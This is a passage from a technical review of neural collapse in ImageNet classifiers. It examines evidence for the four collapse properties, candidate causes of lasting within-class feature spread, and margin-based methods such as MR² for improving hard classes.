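Under full collapse, the rows of W also form a simplex, so they should have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Cui and colleagues plotted the lengths for all 1,000 classes of a ResNet-50 and found them nearly equal, although accuracy ranged from 16% to 100% across classes. Zhu and colleagues show the same for their own ResNet-50.

Zhu and colleagues also state that the angles are unequal, and for this they rely on a measure from Cui and colleagues. For each class i, it averages the cosines between its row and all the rows:

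CMA(i) = (1/C) Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖)

The sum includes the row's cosine with itself, which is 1. In a simplex, the other C − 1 cosines add up to −1, so every class has a value of zero. Cui and colleagues found slightly different values across classes, on a scale marked from −0.005 to 0.005. A value of 0.005 corresponds to an average angle of 89.8 degrees with the other rows, and −0.005 to 90.3 degrees, so the average angles are very close to the simplex's 90.06 degrees.

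But an average near zero is weak evidence about individual pairs. For example, four arrows of equal length that point north, east, south and west each have a value of zero, although some pairs are 90 degrees apart and others 180. The value is zero whenever rows of equal length add up to zero, whatever the angles between them.

Cross-entropy training makes the rows of W add up to almost zero. The predicted probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so the changes that each gradient step makes to the rows cancel out across classes. Only weight decay changes the sum of the rows, shrinking it towards zero. When the rows are also nearly equal in length, each row's average cosine with the others must be close to zero. The small remaining differences between classes are probably due more to slightly unequal lengths than to the angles.

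The two papers also disagree about which classes have larger angles. Zhu and colleagues say that easy classes do. Cui and colleagues, who made the measurement, report that most hard classes have smaller average cosines and therefore larger angles.

The smallest angle between any two rows would be more informative. Zhu and colleagues report 58.4 degrees for an ordinarily trained network but do not name the dataset. If it is ImageNet, at least one pair of rows is more than 30 degrees closer together than in a simplex. This would fit ImageNet's overlapping classes, and it would change the average for a class by only about 0.0005, since the pair contributes one cosine of 0.52 among 1,000.

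### Losses that aim for collapse

Koromilas and colleagues attribute the missing collapse to cross-entropy, which does not constrain the lengths of the features and weights, so a network can lower its loss by making the scores larger without improving the angles. They therefore divide every feature vector and every row of W by its length and drop the bias b. The score is then the cosine between a feature vector and a row of W, divided by a fixed number τ.

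An earlier loss of this type, NormFace, compares each image with all the rows of W. Koromilas and colleagues reverse the comparison. In the first of their two losses, NTCE, the row of the correct class has to match the image better than it matches the other images in the batch. A batch can contain thousands of images, so each row has many more examples to separate itself from. Some of these belong to the same class, however, and the loss pushes them away from their own row. The second loss, NONL, leaves them out of the comparison. For image i with label y, it is

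−log [ exp(cos(w_y, h_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_y, h_j)/τ) ]

where j runs only over images of other classes. In the unconstrained features model with balanced classes and at least as many feature dimensions as classes, all three losses reach their global minimum only when NC1, NC2 and NC3 hold exactly.

In their abstract, Koromilas and colleagues mention four benchmarks, including ImageNet, and say that their new losses come within 5% of neural collapse. The measurements behind this claim are all from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they report accuracy, robustness to corrupted images and transfer, but no values for within-class spread or the angles. They write of "significantly stronger NC geometry" for deeper networks on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, but the accompanying table contains only accuracies. The paper therefore does not show that the new losses produce collapse on ImageNet.

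On the training images of the CIFAR datasets, the change is large. The table gives values for CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second:

| | Cross-entropy | NormFace | NTCE | NONL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within classes | 22.5 / 96.4 | 10.5 / 13.6 | 9.0 / 12.6 | 4.0 / 11.4 |
| Squared distance between images of a class | 0.69 / 1.05 | 0.14 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
| Relative spread implied by that distance | 0.73 / 1.05 | 0.27 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.29 / 0.18 |
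| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.4% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 76.5% |

The effective rank counts the directions in which the scatter extends, weighted by how much each contributes, but does not measure the size of the scatter. For example, the covariances diag(0.5, 0.5) and diag(0.005, 0.005) both have an effective rank of 2, although the second has a hundredth of the variance. The effective rank also cannot fall below 1 while any scatter remains. A low value therefore means that the features of a class vary mostly along a few directions, not that they have nearly stopped varying.

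The squared distances are better evidence for NC1. The third row converts them into relative spread, on the assumption that they are averages over pairs of features of length 1. In that case the average squared distance is 2v_c, and the squared length of the class mean is 1 − v_c. The results are only rough. On CIFAR-100, the reported distance between images and their classifier row is smaller than is possible given these pairwise distances, so the two measures were probably calculated slightly differently.

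By this estimate, the new losses reduce the relative spread on CIFAR to between about 0.16 and 0.3. This is much lower than with cross-entropy in the same experiments, but close to the 0.3285 that Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence against collapse on ImageNet, and a few hundred times their value for MNIST. One paper therefore describes features as nearly collapsed at a level of spread that another would count as not collapsed.

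The cross-entropy results also show that a large spread can occur outside ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the network reached perfect training accuracy, but its features still had not collapsed after 1,000 epochs of training. Unlike Papyan and colleagues, Koromilas and colleagues trained with random crops that could be as small as a fifth of the image, which may explain much of the difference between their results.

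Even if the modified losses bring features closer to collapse on ImageNet, they raise accuracy by only about one percentage point. These gains come from single runs, and the table gives the best result for each loss from three batch sizes. With the smallest batches, of 2,048 images, NONL reached 75.0%, slightly less than cross-entropy.

### The evidence for each of the four properties

None of the ImageNet networks with a published measurement of within-class spread (NC1) had collapsed when training ended. Papyan and colleagues' ratio above 1, the relative spread of about a third and Xu and Liu's index of 0.72 all support this, although they come from different measures and training recipes. The 2020 result from Papyan and colleagues matters most for the original conjecture because their networks had fitted the training images. The spread might still tend to zero with much longer training,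 since their ratio did fall over the 300 epochs. The data do show that within-class spread does not collapse as quickly or as completely on ImageNet as on MNIST.

The evidence for NC2 is mixed. Classifier rows have nearly equal lengths in ordinary networks, and Papyan and colleagues report that the lengths and angles of both the rows and the class means became more equal during training. But with 1,000 classes, angles near 90 degrees are expected even without a simplex, and the averages from Cui and colleagues cannot show whether the angles differ between pairs. Some deviation from a simplex would not be surprising, since NC2 can lag far behind NC1 even on small datasets. In the experiments of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, the distance from a simplex shrank only by a factor of 2.6 to 5.2, while the collapse ratio fell by two to three orders of magnitude.

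The ImageNet evidence for NC3 is the 2020 curves, in which the distance between the rows of W and the class means decreased during training. The usual proof of NC3 does not apply while the within-class spread persists, so the alignment must have another cause, perhaps scatter of similar size in all directions. The decrease also does not show that the distance reaches zero, and the relevant measurements from Koromilas and colleagues are again from CIFAR.

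NC4 seems to need the least collapse. In the 2020 runs, the network's prediction differed from the class with the nearest mean on fewer and fewer test images as training continued. Koromilas and colleagues tested this separately with supervised contrastive learning, which trains features without a classifier by pulling images of the same class together and pushing other images away. Researchers normally then train a linear classifier on the finished features. Koromilas and colleagues instead used the class means as the rows of W, and accuracy on ImageNet was 75.1% with both methods.

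The two classifiers in that comparison used different features, however. The class means came from an extra 128-dimensional output layer, while the trained classifier used the 2,048 features below it. In a version without the extra layer, the class means reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a trained linear classifier and 72.1% for one with normalised features and weights. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also disagree on some images. Still, class means can classify ImageNet about as well as a trained linear layer even where exact NC2 is impossible, since 128 dimensions are far too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes.

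## Possible causes of the remaining spread

Few ImageNet experiments change one condition at a time while tracking within-class spread, so most evidence about its causes comes from smaller datasets and theory. In their 2020 runs, Papyan and colleagues found substantial spread even though they used no augmentation, their networks classified at least 99.6% of the training images correctly, and their ResNet had more than enough feature dimensions for a simplex. Conditions absent from those runs, such as augmentation, cannot explain the spread in them, although they may add to the spread in ordinary networks.

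### Training that stops too early

A network can fit its training images long before its features stop contracting. Sakamoto and Sato analyse gradient descent on squared error with step size η and weight decay of strength λ. Up to constant factors, their theorem gives these times:

- steps to fit the training images: (1/η) × log(1/ε₁)
- steps to collapse: (1/(λη)) × log(1/ε₂)

After the fitting time, the loss is at most ε₁. After the collapse time, the spread is at most a constant times ε₁ + ε₂. Here the spread is the average squared distance from the class mean, divided by the squared length of the longest feature vector. Only the collapse time depends on λ. The loss alone pushes the network to fit the images, but reducing the spread relies on weight decay, which shrinks the weights by only a fraction λη per step.

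With the weight decay (λ) of 0.0001 and initial step size (η) of 0.1 that He and colleagues used on ImageNet, 1/(λη) is 100,000 steps. Two tenfold cuts in the step size raise it to 10 million. The theorem leaves out constants, so we can't use these numbers to predict when collapse happens, only to see how much the cuts slow it down. In the 2020 ImageNet runs, about 95% of the total weight decay (the sum of λη over all steps) came before the first cut. Another 300 epochs at the final step size would have added only 2%.

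The theorem assumes a fully connected network whose layers narrow towards the output, a smooth activation function and special starting weights. The training times it gives are long enough to guarantee collapse, but collapse could happen sooner. The theorem also requires λ to be small relative to ε₁, so for a fixed weight decay it does not guarantee that the spread goes to zero, however long training continues.

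Sakamoto and Sato's experiments agree with the predicted order of events. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST, with starting weights eight times larger than usual. The spread fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted its training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Large starting weights are known to lengthen this delay, so it may be much shorter in an ordinary network.

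Evidence from ordinary training comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, which tested four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird | ResNet-50 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | BERT-Base |
| MultiNLI | one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | BERT-Base |

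BERT-Base is a language model, and both networks were pretrained on other data. The collapse ratio fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. Ordinary runs therefore stop before collapse, but training a few times longer may not produce it.

Two details of the measurement weaken this conclusion. The ResNet-50 feature vectors had 100,352 entries, which is 2,048 filters times 49 image positions. The researchers therefore seem to have measured the features before the network averages each filter over the image. At that stage, two photographs with a bird in different corners have different features, even if their averages are the same. The researchers also estimated the ratio from three or ten random vectors, because an exact calculation would have needed at least about 150 gigabytes of memory. With two classes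 and ten vectors, the standard error of the estimate is at least 45%, which could hide a slow decline.

Longer training reduces the spread on small datasets. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's fully connected networks, the collapse ratio kept falling at every layer as training continued. The best test on ImageNet would be to train many times longer than usual while keeping the step size high. If the spread levelled off well above zero, early stopping could not fully explain the remaining spread.

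### Data augmentation

Augmentation keeps adding variation within each class, which Zhu and colleagues consider one obstacle to collapse. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) states that strong augmentation often prevents networks from reaching the terminal phase.

Even mild augmentation can have this effect. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares two ResNet-152s, one trained with random mirror images and one without. The network trained with mirror images did not reach 100% training accuracy, and its features did not collapse. The comparison uses UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. A UMAP plot can show whether the classes form separate clusters, but it distorts distances, so it is poor evidence of how tight the clusters are. The paper's numerical measurements on ImageNet show only moderate convergence towards collapse, much like the 2020 curves.

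Augmentation does not change the ideal solution in the unconstrained features model. In the convexity argument, each altered version counts as another image with the same label, so the optimal feature for all of them is still the class mean. A real network may be unable to map them all to that point. A tight crop can contain only grass or sky, and if nearly identical crops come from photographs of different classes, no network can map each crop to the mean of its own class, however long it trains.

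Augmentation may also leave spread in a network that fits its training images, as in Koromilas and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100. But it cannot be the only cause on ImageNet, because the 2020 runs did not use it. Researchers could measure how much spread it adds by training the same ImageNet network with and without augmentation for the same number of steps, then comparing the spread on unaltered training photographs.

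### Weight decay and the optimiser

Weight decay sets the speed of collapse in Sakamoto and Sato's theorem, and its effect also depends on the optimiser. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small ResNets and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They did 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each, using six optimisers and varying the step size, weight decay and momentum. About 2,500 runs reached at least 99% training accuracy.

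Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for all parameters. Adam rescales each parameter's step according to the typical size of its recent gradients. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and can be added in two ways. Coupled weight decay adds this pull to the gradient, so Adam rescales it too. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly, in a separate operation. AdamW and SGDW are the versions of Adam and SGD with decoupled weight decay.

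The table shows results for a ResNet-9 on FashionMNIST. The "2020-style setting" column gives results for training that follows the setup of Papyan and colleagues. The last two columns show, for each optimiser, the run in which the classifier rows lined up best with the class means.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Collapse ratio, 2020-style setting | Collapse ratio, best-aligned run | Distance from NC3, best-aligned run |
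|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. The table supports this for classifier alignment, since AdamW stays much further from NC3 than the other optimisers. But AdamW can make within-class spread as small as any other optimiser can. The AdamW run with a ratio of 0.01 used a weight decay of 5, compared with 0.05 for the other three, so the ratio in the 2020-style setting may be high because the decay was too weak.

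The theory behind their conclusion also concerns the classifier. If NC2 and NC3 hold, the rows of W must add up to zero. Under SGD, weight decay shrinks their sum exponentially. Zhao and colleagues compare this with a simplified AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, with the features fixed in a collapsed arrangement. For each feature coordinate, the entry for one class moves up one unit and the entries for the other C − 1 classes each move down one unit. Unlike the changes under SGD, these do not cancel out across classes, and the sum of the rows settles at a size of (C − 2)/λ in every coordinate. This nonzero sum prevents full collapse, but the analysis cannot show whether AdamW causes spread, because it assumes that the spread is already zero.

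Training without weight decay left more within-class spread. With SGD on FashionMNIST, the collapse ratio was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs without weight decay, although the network had fitted every training image by epoch 40. The best-aligned SGD run with weight decay reached 0.02 in 200 epochs. Zhao and colleagues note that networks without weight decay might still collapse eventually, but training ten times longer reduced the spread only slightly.

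Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also brought networks trained with SGD closer to collapse. Runs with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 ended at almost the same training loss but with very different geometry. One possible reason is that momentum lengthens the effective steps, by a factor of about 3.3 at 0.7 and 10 at 0.9. The network with more momentum would then have undergone about three times as much weight decay.

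Zhao and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs with Adam and AdamW, and reported that AdamW again failed to produce full collapse. These runs are a weak test of whether AdamW can remove the spread, because the weight decay was so slight. At the largest value they tried, 0.001, with a step size of 0.0003, weight decay shrinks each weight by three parts in ten million per step. A million steps would shrink it by only about 26%.

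The 2020 ImageNet runs used SGD, so the problem with AdamW does not apply to them. But their weight decay was a fifth of the value used for the smaller datasets, and the time-scale theorem suggests that this could make collapse take five times as long. Researchers could test this by repeating the runs with stronger weight decay. If the spread stayed the same while the networks still fitted their training images, weak decay would be an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues found that networks stop learning when weight decay is too strong, which limits how far researchers could increase it. That limit may be lower on ImageNet, where the network also has to memorise many doubtful labels.

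### Wrong and ambiguous labels

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, lists noise-free labels among the usual conditions for collapse, meaning that images with nearly identical features should belong to the same class. ImageNet violates this condition. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original validation labels wrong, and the training class "tiger cat" contains many tigers and tabbies. If two nearly identical photographs have different labels, the network must either give them the same features, which puts one of them far from its class mean, or learn to separate them by some irrelevant detail.

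A rough calculation shows how much spread wrong labels could produce. Suppose that 12% of the images in every class really show other classes, spread evenly over many of them, and that everything else has collapsed to a simplex. The trace ratio then depends on where the network puts the mislabelled images:

| Position of the mislabelled images | Trace ratio |
|---|---|
| at the mean of the class they really show | about 0.29 |
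| halfway between that mean and the mean of their labelled class | about 0.06 |

A network that has memorised a wrong label needs to move the image only slightly past the halfway point between the two classes, because that point is the boundary between them. In the 2020 runs, at most 0.4% of the training images were still misclassified. If all of these were at the mean of another class, they would add only about 0.008 to the trace ratio.

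When the class means form a simplex, the collapse ratio is never larger than the trace ratio, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the value above 1 in the 2020 runs. Wrong labels could matter more for similar classes, such as tabbies and tiger cats, whose means may lie close together, because the collapse ratio gives extra weight to scatter in directions where class means barely differ. The share of wrong labels in the training set may also differ from 12%, since Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation images.

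Images with several objects, about a third of the validation set, cause a similar problem, especially with augmentation. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor but has only one label. A random crop can contain just the mouse and still have the label "keyboard", while crops from other photographs show similar mice labelled correctly.

Wide networks collapsed even on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so memorisation can remove much of the spread that wrong labels cause. This suggests that wrong labels mainly slow collapse, unless the images are too similar for the network to distinguish. Researchers could test their effect on ImageNet by checking the labels of a sample of training images and comparing how far the correctly and wrongly labelled ones lie from their class means. If the correctly labelled images were scattered almost as widely as the wrongly labelled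 ones, wrong labels would not be a major direct cause of the spread.

### More classes than the features have room for

The means of 1,000 classes need at least 999 dimensions to form a simplex, more than the 768 features of a Base vision transformer or the 512 of a ResNet-18. The features of each class can still shrink to their mean, wherever it lies.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out which arrangements replace the simplex. They fix all feature vectors and classifier rows at length 1 and divide the scores by a number τ, called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, only the image whose correct class has the smallest lead in score over a wrong class affects the loss. The best classifier rows then maximize the smallest distance from any row to the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages). They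 call this arrangement a softmax code.

For four classes in two dimensions, the softmax code is a square, for example with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The convex hull of the last three rows is a triangle whose closest point to (1, 0) is the origin, so its distance from (1, 0) is 1. By symmetry, each row is at distance 1 from the hull of the other three. In general, a softmax code in two dimensions is a regular polygon, and when there are enough dimensions for a simplex, the code is the simplex.

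The features of each class still coincide in this setting. For each class, exactly one feature vector of length 1 gives the largest lead over all other classes, so all images of the class must have this vector. It points from the nearest point of the hull towards the row of the class. The exception is a "rattler", a class whose row is further from the others than it needs to be. Its features can move a little without reducing the smallest lead, so they do not have to coincide. Rattlers seem to be rare. In a closely related problem, they occur in only 31 of 182 known solutions, not counting the cases where they are impossible.

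In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) settle the case p + 2 ≤ C ≤ 2p, where C is the number of classes and p is the number of features. This covers 1,000 classes with 768 or 512 features. They prove that the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements in which all rows are at least 90 degrees apart. There are no rattlers, and every image's feature vector equals the row of its class, so both NC1 and NC3 hold.

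There are many such arrangements, and cross-entropy with a temperature above zero favours some over others. Alcala and colleagues compare them on the assumption that the features still equal the classifier rows. The best ones consist of several smaller simplices at right angles to one another. A simplex of k points takes up k − 1 dimensions, so filling all p dimensions with C points requires exactly C − p simplices. At high temperatures the best simplices are as equal in size as possible. At low temperatures, all but at most one are pairs of opposite points. For 1,000 classes this gives:

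| Network | Features | Simplices | High temperature | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vision transformer | 768 | 232 | 160 with four points, 72 with five | 231 opposite pairs, one with 538 points |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 488 | 464 opposite pairs, 24 triangles | 487 opposite pairs, one with 26 points |

The distances between classes are no longer all equal, so it matters which class gets which position. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two features on cars, cats, dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10. In all five trials, cats and dogs ended up at adjacent corners of the square. When they fixed cats and dogs at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that kept them adjacent.

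A shortage of dimensions does not stop the spread from shrinking in practice either. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only ten features on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the collapse ratio approached zero when the temperature was low. Their network had ten classes per feature, whereas a Base vision transformer on ImageNet has about 1.3. They fixed the length of the features and used a low temperature, which ordinary ImageNet training does not do, but the convexity argument for NC1 also works with any number of dimensions. The ResNet-152 in the 2020 runs had 2,048 features for 1,000 classes and still did not collapse. A shortage of dimensions can therefore explain why a vision transformer has no exact simplex, but not why ImageNet features remain spread out.

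### Visually diverse classes

Images in an ImageNet class can differ in viewpoint, lighting, background and the type of object shown. A network may not be flexible enough to remove all these differences from its features, even if it can separate the classes.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows how within-class spread can remain in a two-layer network. The theory assumes that inputs of the same class point in broadly similar directions, while inputs of different classes are at least 90 degrees apart. After training, all features of a class have the same direction but can have different lengths. Each feature's length depends on how far its input extends in a particular direction, so inputs that differ in that direction produce features of different lengths. If two images have feature lengths of 2 and 3, for example, the relative spread is 0.2. Scaling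 all features to the same length would remove this spread.

Photographs do not satisfy the assumption about angles. The cosine distances in Xu and Liu's ImageNet networks show that features of the same class differ in direction as well as length. The two-layer network shows that differences between inputs can cause lasting spread, but it is not a model of an ImageNet classifier.

Comparisons between datasets also suggest that a dataset's difficulty affects the remaining spread. Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast between MNIST and ImageNet in the 2020 runs to the number of classes, the number of images and the complexity of their content. These three factors change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. According to *Unpacking Softmax*, the features of simple datasets may collapse in a network's early layers, whereas complex datasets need the whole network. By extension,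 ImageNet might need more layers than current networks have.

The experiment with random labels is the strongest evidence that diversity within classes is not enough to cause the remaining spread. Images in a random class have only the label in common, so these classes are as diverse as the dataset allows, and wide networks still collapsed on them. Diversity should therefore prevent collapse only if the network is too small for the task, which may be the case on ImageNet.

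Researchers could test whether limited network flexibility causes the remaining spread by training increasingly large networks on the same ImageNet images, with the same total weight decay and close to zero training error. If it does, the spread should shrink as the networks grow. To test whether visual diversity is a cause, they could compare two groups of ImageNet classes that have the same number of classes and images but differ in visual variety. Equal spread in both groups would count against diversity as a cause.

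### What longer training would remove

How much longer training could achieve depends on which of these causes is at work:

| Cause | Would longer training remove the spread? |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Yes, if the step size stays high enough |
| Weak weight decay | Probably, but the time needed grows as 1/λ |
| No weight decay | Unclear; 2,000 epochs were not enough on FashionMNIST |
| Augmentation | Only if the network can tell apart altered images from different classes |
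| Wrong labels | Mostly, except where nearly identical images have different labels |
| Too few feature dimensions | They do not cause the spread, but the lack of an exact simplex is permanent |
| Visual diversity | Only if the network is flexible enough |

AdamW is not in the table because its lasting effect is on classifier alignment (NC3). When Zhao and colleagues extended training to 2,000 epochs, the collapse ratio improved for some values of weight decay, but the distance from NC3 barely changed.

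The most plausible explanations for the remaining spread in the 2020 ImageNet runs are too little total weight decay and a network that is not flexible enough for the images. A longer run at a high step size should bring the spread close to zero if the cause is too little weight decay. If the network is not flexible enough, the spread should level off, and only a larger network would reduce it further.

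## Unequal spread and unequal accuracy between classes

Feature spread differs greatly between classes, which a single value for all of ImageNet, such as the average relative spread of 0.3285, does not show. Cui and colleagues found that the classes a network recognises least reliably also have the most scattered features, although every class has roughly the same number of training images. Under NC1, the spread of every class tends to zero, so these differences would also disappear. If spread causes errors, making the features more compact should help the weakest classes most.

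### Easy and hard classes

On the ImageNet validation images, the accuracy of Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50 ranged from 100% for "ostrich" to 16% (8 of 50 images) for "screen". They sorted the classes by this network's accuracy, split them into three equal groups and tested two other networks on the same groups. They also tested CLIP, an image-text model like OpenCLIP, without training it on ImageNet's labels, and grouped the classes by CLIP's own accuracy for that test.

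| Network | Easy | Medium | Hard | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 100% | 16% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% | 100% | 16% |
| Base vision transformer | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 100% | 20% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 84.3% | 61.8% | 33.4% | 100% | 0% |

Some of this gap is due to chance, because 50 images give only a rough estimate of a class's accuracy. If every class had a true accuracy of 77.8%, the ResNet-50's overall figure, and the classes were sorted by measured accuracy, the easy third would still be about 13 points ahead of the hard third. The actual gap is 34 points.

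Cui and colleagues plotted the variance of the ResNet-50's features for each class and found that it rose from the easy classes to the hard ones. They give "velvet" as an example of a hard class. Velvet is a material, so the class includes bags, people's clothes and clothes for pets, and many of its photographs could also belong to other classes. Photographs of ostriches, by contrast, mostly show one distinctive object in a simple scene.

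The low accuracy of hard classes could come from the features or from a linear classifier biased against some classes. Cui and colleagues first replaced the classifier with a vote among the 20 training images whose features were closest to those of the new image. They then trained networks in which the rows of W were fixed as a simplex, so that no class could have a better position than another. Accuracy remained very unequal in both cases, which suggests that the features are the cause.

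Cui and colleagues also looked at which classes the network wrongly predicts. Once training converges, the probabilities that the network gives a class, summed over all training images, equal the number of images in that class. This holds because the gradient of the cross-entropy for each score is the predicted probability minus the target, and these gradients must sum to zero over the training set. If a class has 1,300 images and receives an average probability of 0.6 on them, its own images contribute 780, so other images must contribute 520. In a balanced dataset, a class that the network recognises poorly must therefore receive more probability on other classes' images. Cui and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet, where most of the confusion was among the hard classes.

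This relation does not explain why particular classes are hard. It also holds in a network that has memorised its training images and assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class on each one. Such a network can still be more accurate on some classes than on others when it classifies new images.

Wrong or incomplete labels explain part of the inequality in accuracy. When Cui and colleagues used revised validation labels that allow several per image, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%, which removed about a third of the gap between the best and worst classes. Label problems can increase both the measured error and the spread of a class, so the two could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

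Another possible reason is uneven sampling within a class. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) describes each class as a collection of clusters, the small ones being harder to learn. For example, the velvet class might have enough images in total but very few of velvet clothes for pets. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) reports a correlation above 0.9 between a class's error rate and its number of hard images in balanced datasets. This correlation is not very surprising, because a class with many images that are hard for networks to classify should have a high error rate.

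Giving hard classes more weight in the loss helps them only at the expense of the others. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on hard classes by about 2 points, lowered it on easy classes by about 1.4, and slightly reduced overall accuracy. Zhu and colleagues looked for a method without this trade-off.

### A bound with a separate margin for each class

Their method, MR², starts from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error rate on new images that holds with high probability. The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest wrong score. Zhu and colleagues choose a target margin γ_c for each class and derive the bound in four steps:

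1. Define a margin loss that is 0 if the margin is at least γ_c, rises in a straight line as the margin shrinks, and reaches 1 when the margin is zero or negative. Its average is never below the error rate.
2. Allow for the fact that a flexible classifier can fit accidents in the training images. The proof measures this flexibility by how well the scores could match random plus and minus signs. A larger γ_c makes the margin loss less steep, so images of class c add less to this term.
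3. Limit the length of each row of W to at most Λ. A row matches the random signs best if it points along the signed sum of all feature vectors, each divided by the target margin of its class. Averaged over the signs, only the squared lengths of the feature vectors remain, and their mean for class c is ‖μ_c‖² + v_c.
4. Replace the margin loss with cross-entropy divided by ln 2, which is never smaller and is easier to train with.

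With a_c = ‖μ_c‖² + v_c, the result is

error ≤ (1/ln 2) × loss + (4√2 Λ C/√N) × √(Σ_c a_c/γ_c²) + smaller terms

Here N is the number of training images, and the loss is the cross-entropy after dividing each image's scores by the γ_c of its class. Larger target margins shrink the second (complexity) term but make the loss harder to lower. Zhu and colleagues therefore hold the average target margin fixed and ask how best to divide it among the classes.

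Minimising Σ_c a_c/γ_c² with the sum of the γ_c held constant makes γ_c proportional to the cube root of a_c. This is because, at the minimum, a small increase in γ_c must reduce Σ_c a_c/γ_c² at the same rate for every class, and that rate is 2a_c/γ_c³.

Take two classes with a_c equal to 1 and 8, and an average target margin of 1. The cube roots are 1 and 2, so the best target margins are 2/3 and 4/3:

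| | Equal target margins | Cube-root target margins |
|---|---|---|
| Target margins | 1 and 1 | 2/3 and 4/3 |
| a_c/γ_c², first class | 1 | 2.25 |
| a_c/γ_c², second class | 8 | 4.5 |
| Square root of the sum | 3 | 2.60 |

The square root of the sum, the part of the complexity term that depends on the target margins, falls by 13%. The ratio between the two classes' contributions falls from 8 to 2. Target margins proportional to the square root of a_c would make the contributions equal, but the square root of the sum would then be 2.71, slightly above the minimum.

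### The two losses in MR²

During training, MR² keeps running averages of ‖μ_c‖² and v_c and uses them to update the target margins. It then divides each image's scores by the target margin γ_c of its correct class before computing the cross-entropy. With two classes and a lead of 2 points for the correct one, the usual loss of 0.127 becomes 0.049 if the target margin is 2/3 and 0.201 if it is 4/3. An image whose class has a target margin of 4/3 needs twice the lead to reach the same loss as one whose class has a target margin of 2/3.

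Earlier methods for unbalanced datasets also use class-specific margins, but they set each class's margin by its number of images. When all classes have the same size, the margins are equal and don't help any particular class.

The second loss makes each class more compact. For image i it is

ln [1 + Σ_j exp(‖h_i − h_j‖² − 2v̄)]

where j runs over the other training images of the same class and v̄ is the average of v_c over all classes. Two random images of class c are a squared distance of 2v_c apart on average, so the threshold 2v̄ corresponds to a class with average spread. Suppose v̄ is 1. A pair at a squared distance of 1 adds only 0.37 to the sum, whereas a pair at a squared distance of 5 adds about 20. The loss therefore acts mainly on widely separated pairs, and these are more common in classes with a large spread.

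The total training loss is the modified cross-entropy plus λ times the compactness loss. On CIFAR-100, the best settings were an average target margin of about 2 and a λ of about 0.5, but overall accuracy changed by only 0.2 points for λ between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested MR² on networks trained from scratch and on networks pretrained in other ways. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, and MoCo v2 trains it to recognise altered versions of the same image. Both work without labels. They trained all the weights of the CLIP and MAE networks on ImageNet, but for MoCo v2 they trained only a new linear classifier on unchanged features. The arrows show accuracy without and with MR²:

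| Dataset and network | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 84.5 → 85.9 | 71.0 → 73.8 | 56.7 → 61.9 | 70.9 → 73.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 from scratch | 88.5 → 89.9 | 74.1 → 76.9 | 52.6 → 55.9 | 71.7 → 74.2 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 91.1 → 91.5 | 78.3 → 79.7 | 56.4 → 59.6 | 75.2 → 76.9 |
| ImageNet, MAE vision transformer | 94.5 → 94.8 | 83.9 → 85.3 | 62.7 → 66.1 | 80.4 → 82.0 |
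| ImageNet, MoCo v2 ResNet-50 | 89.0 → 89.6 | 73.5 → 74.8 | 50.7 → 52.7 | 71.1 → 72.4 |

Every group improved in every experiment, and the hard classes gained the most points. Their gains were much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation below 0.4 points over three runs. Thirteen other methods raised accuracy on the hard classes by less. The best of them, FairDRO, raised it by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on ImageNet.

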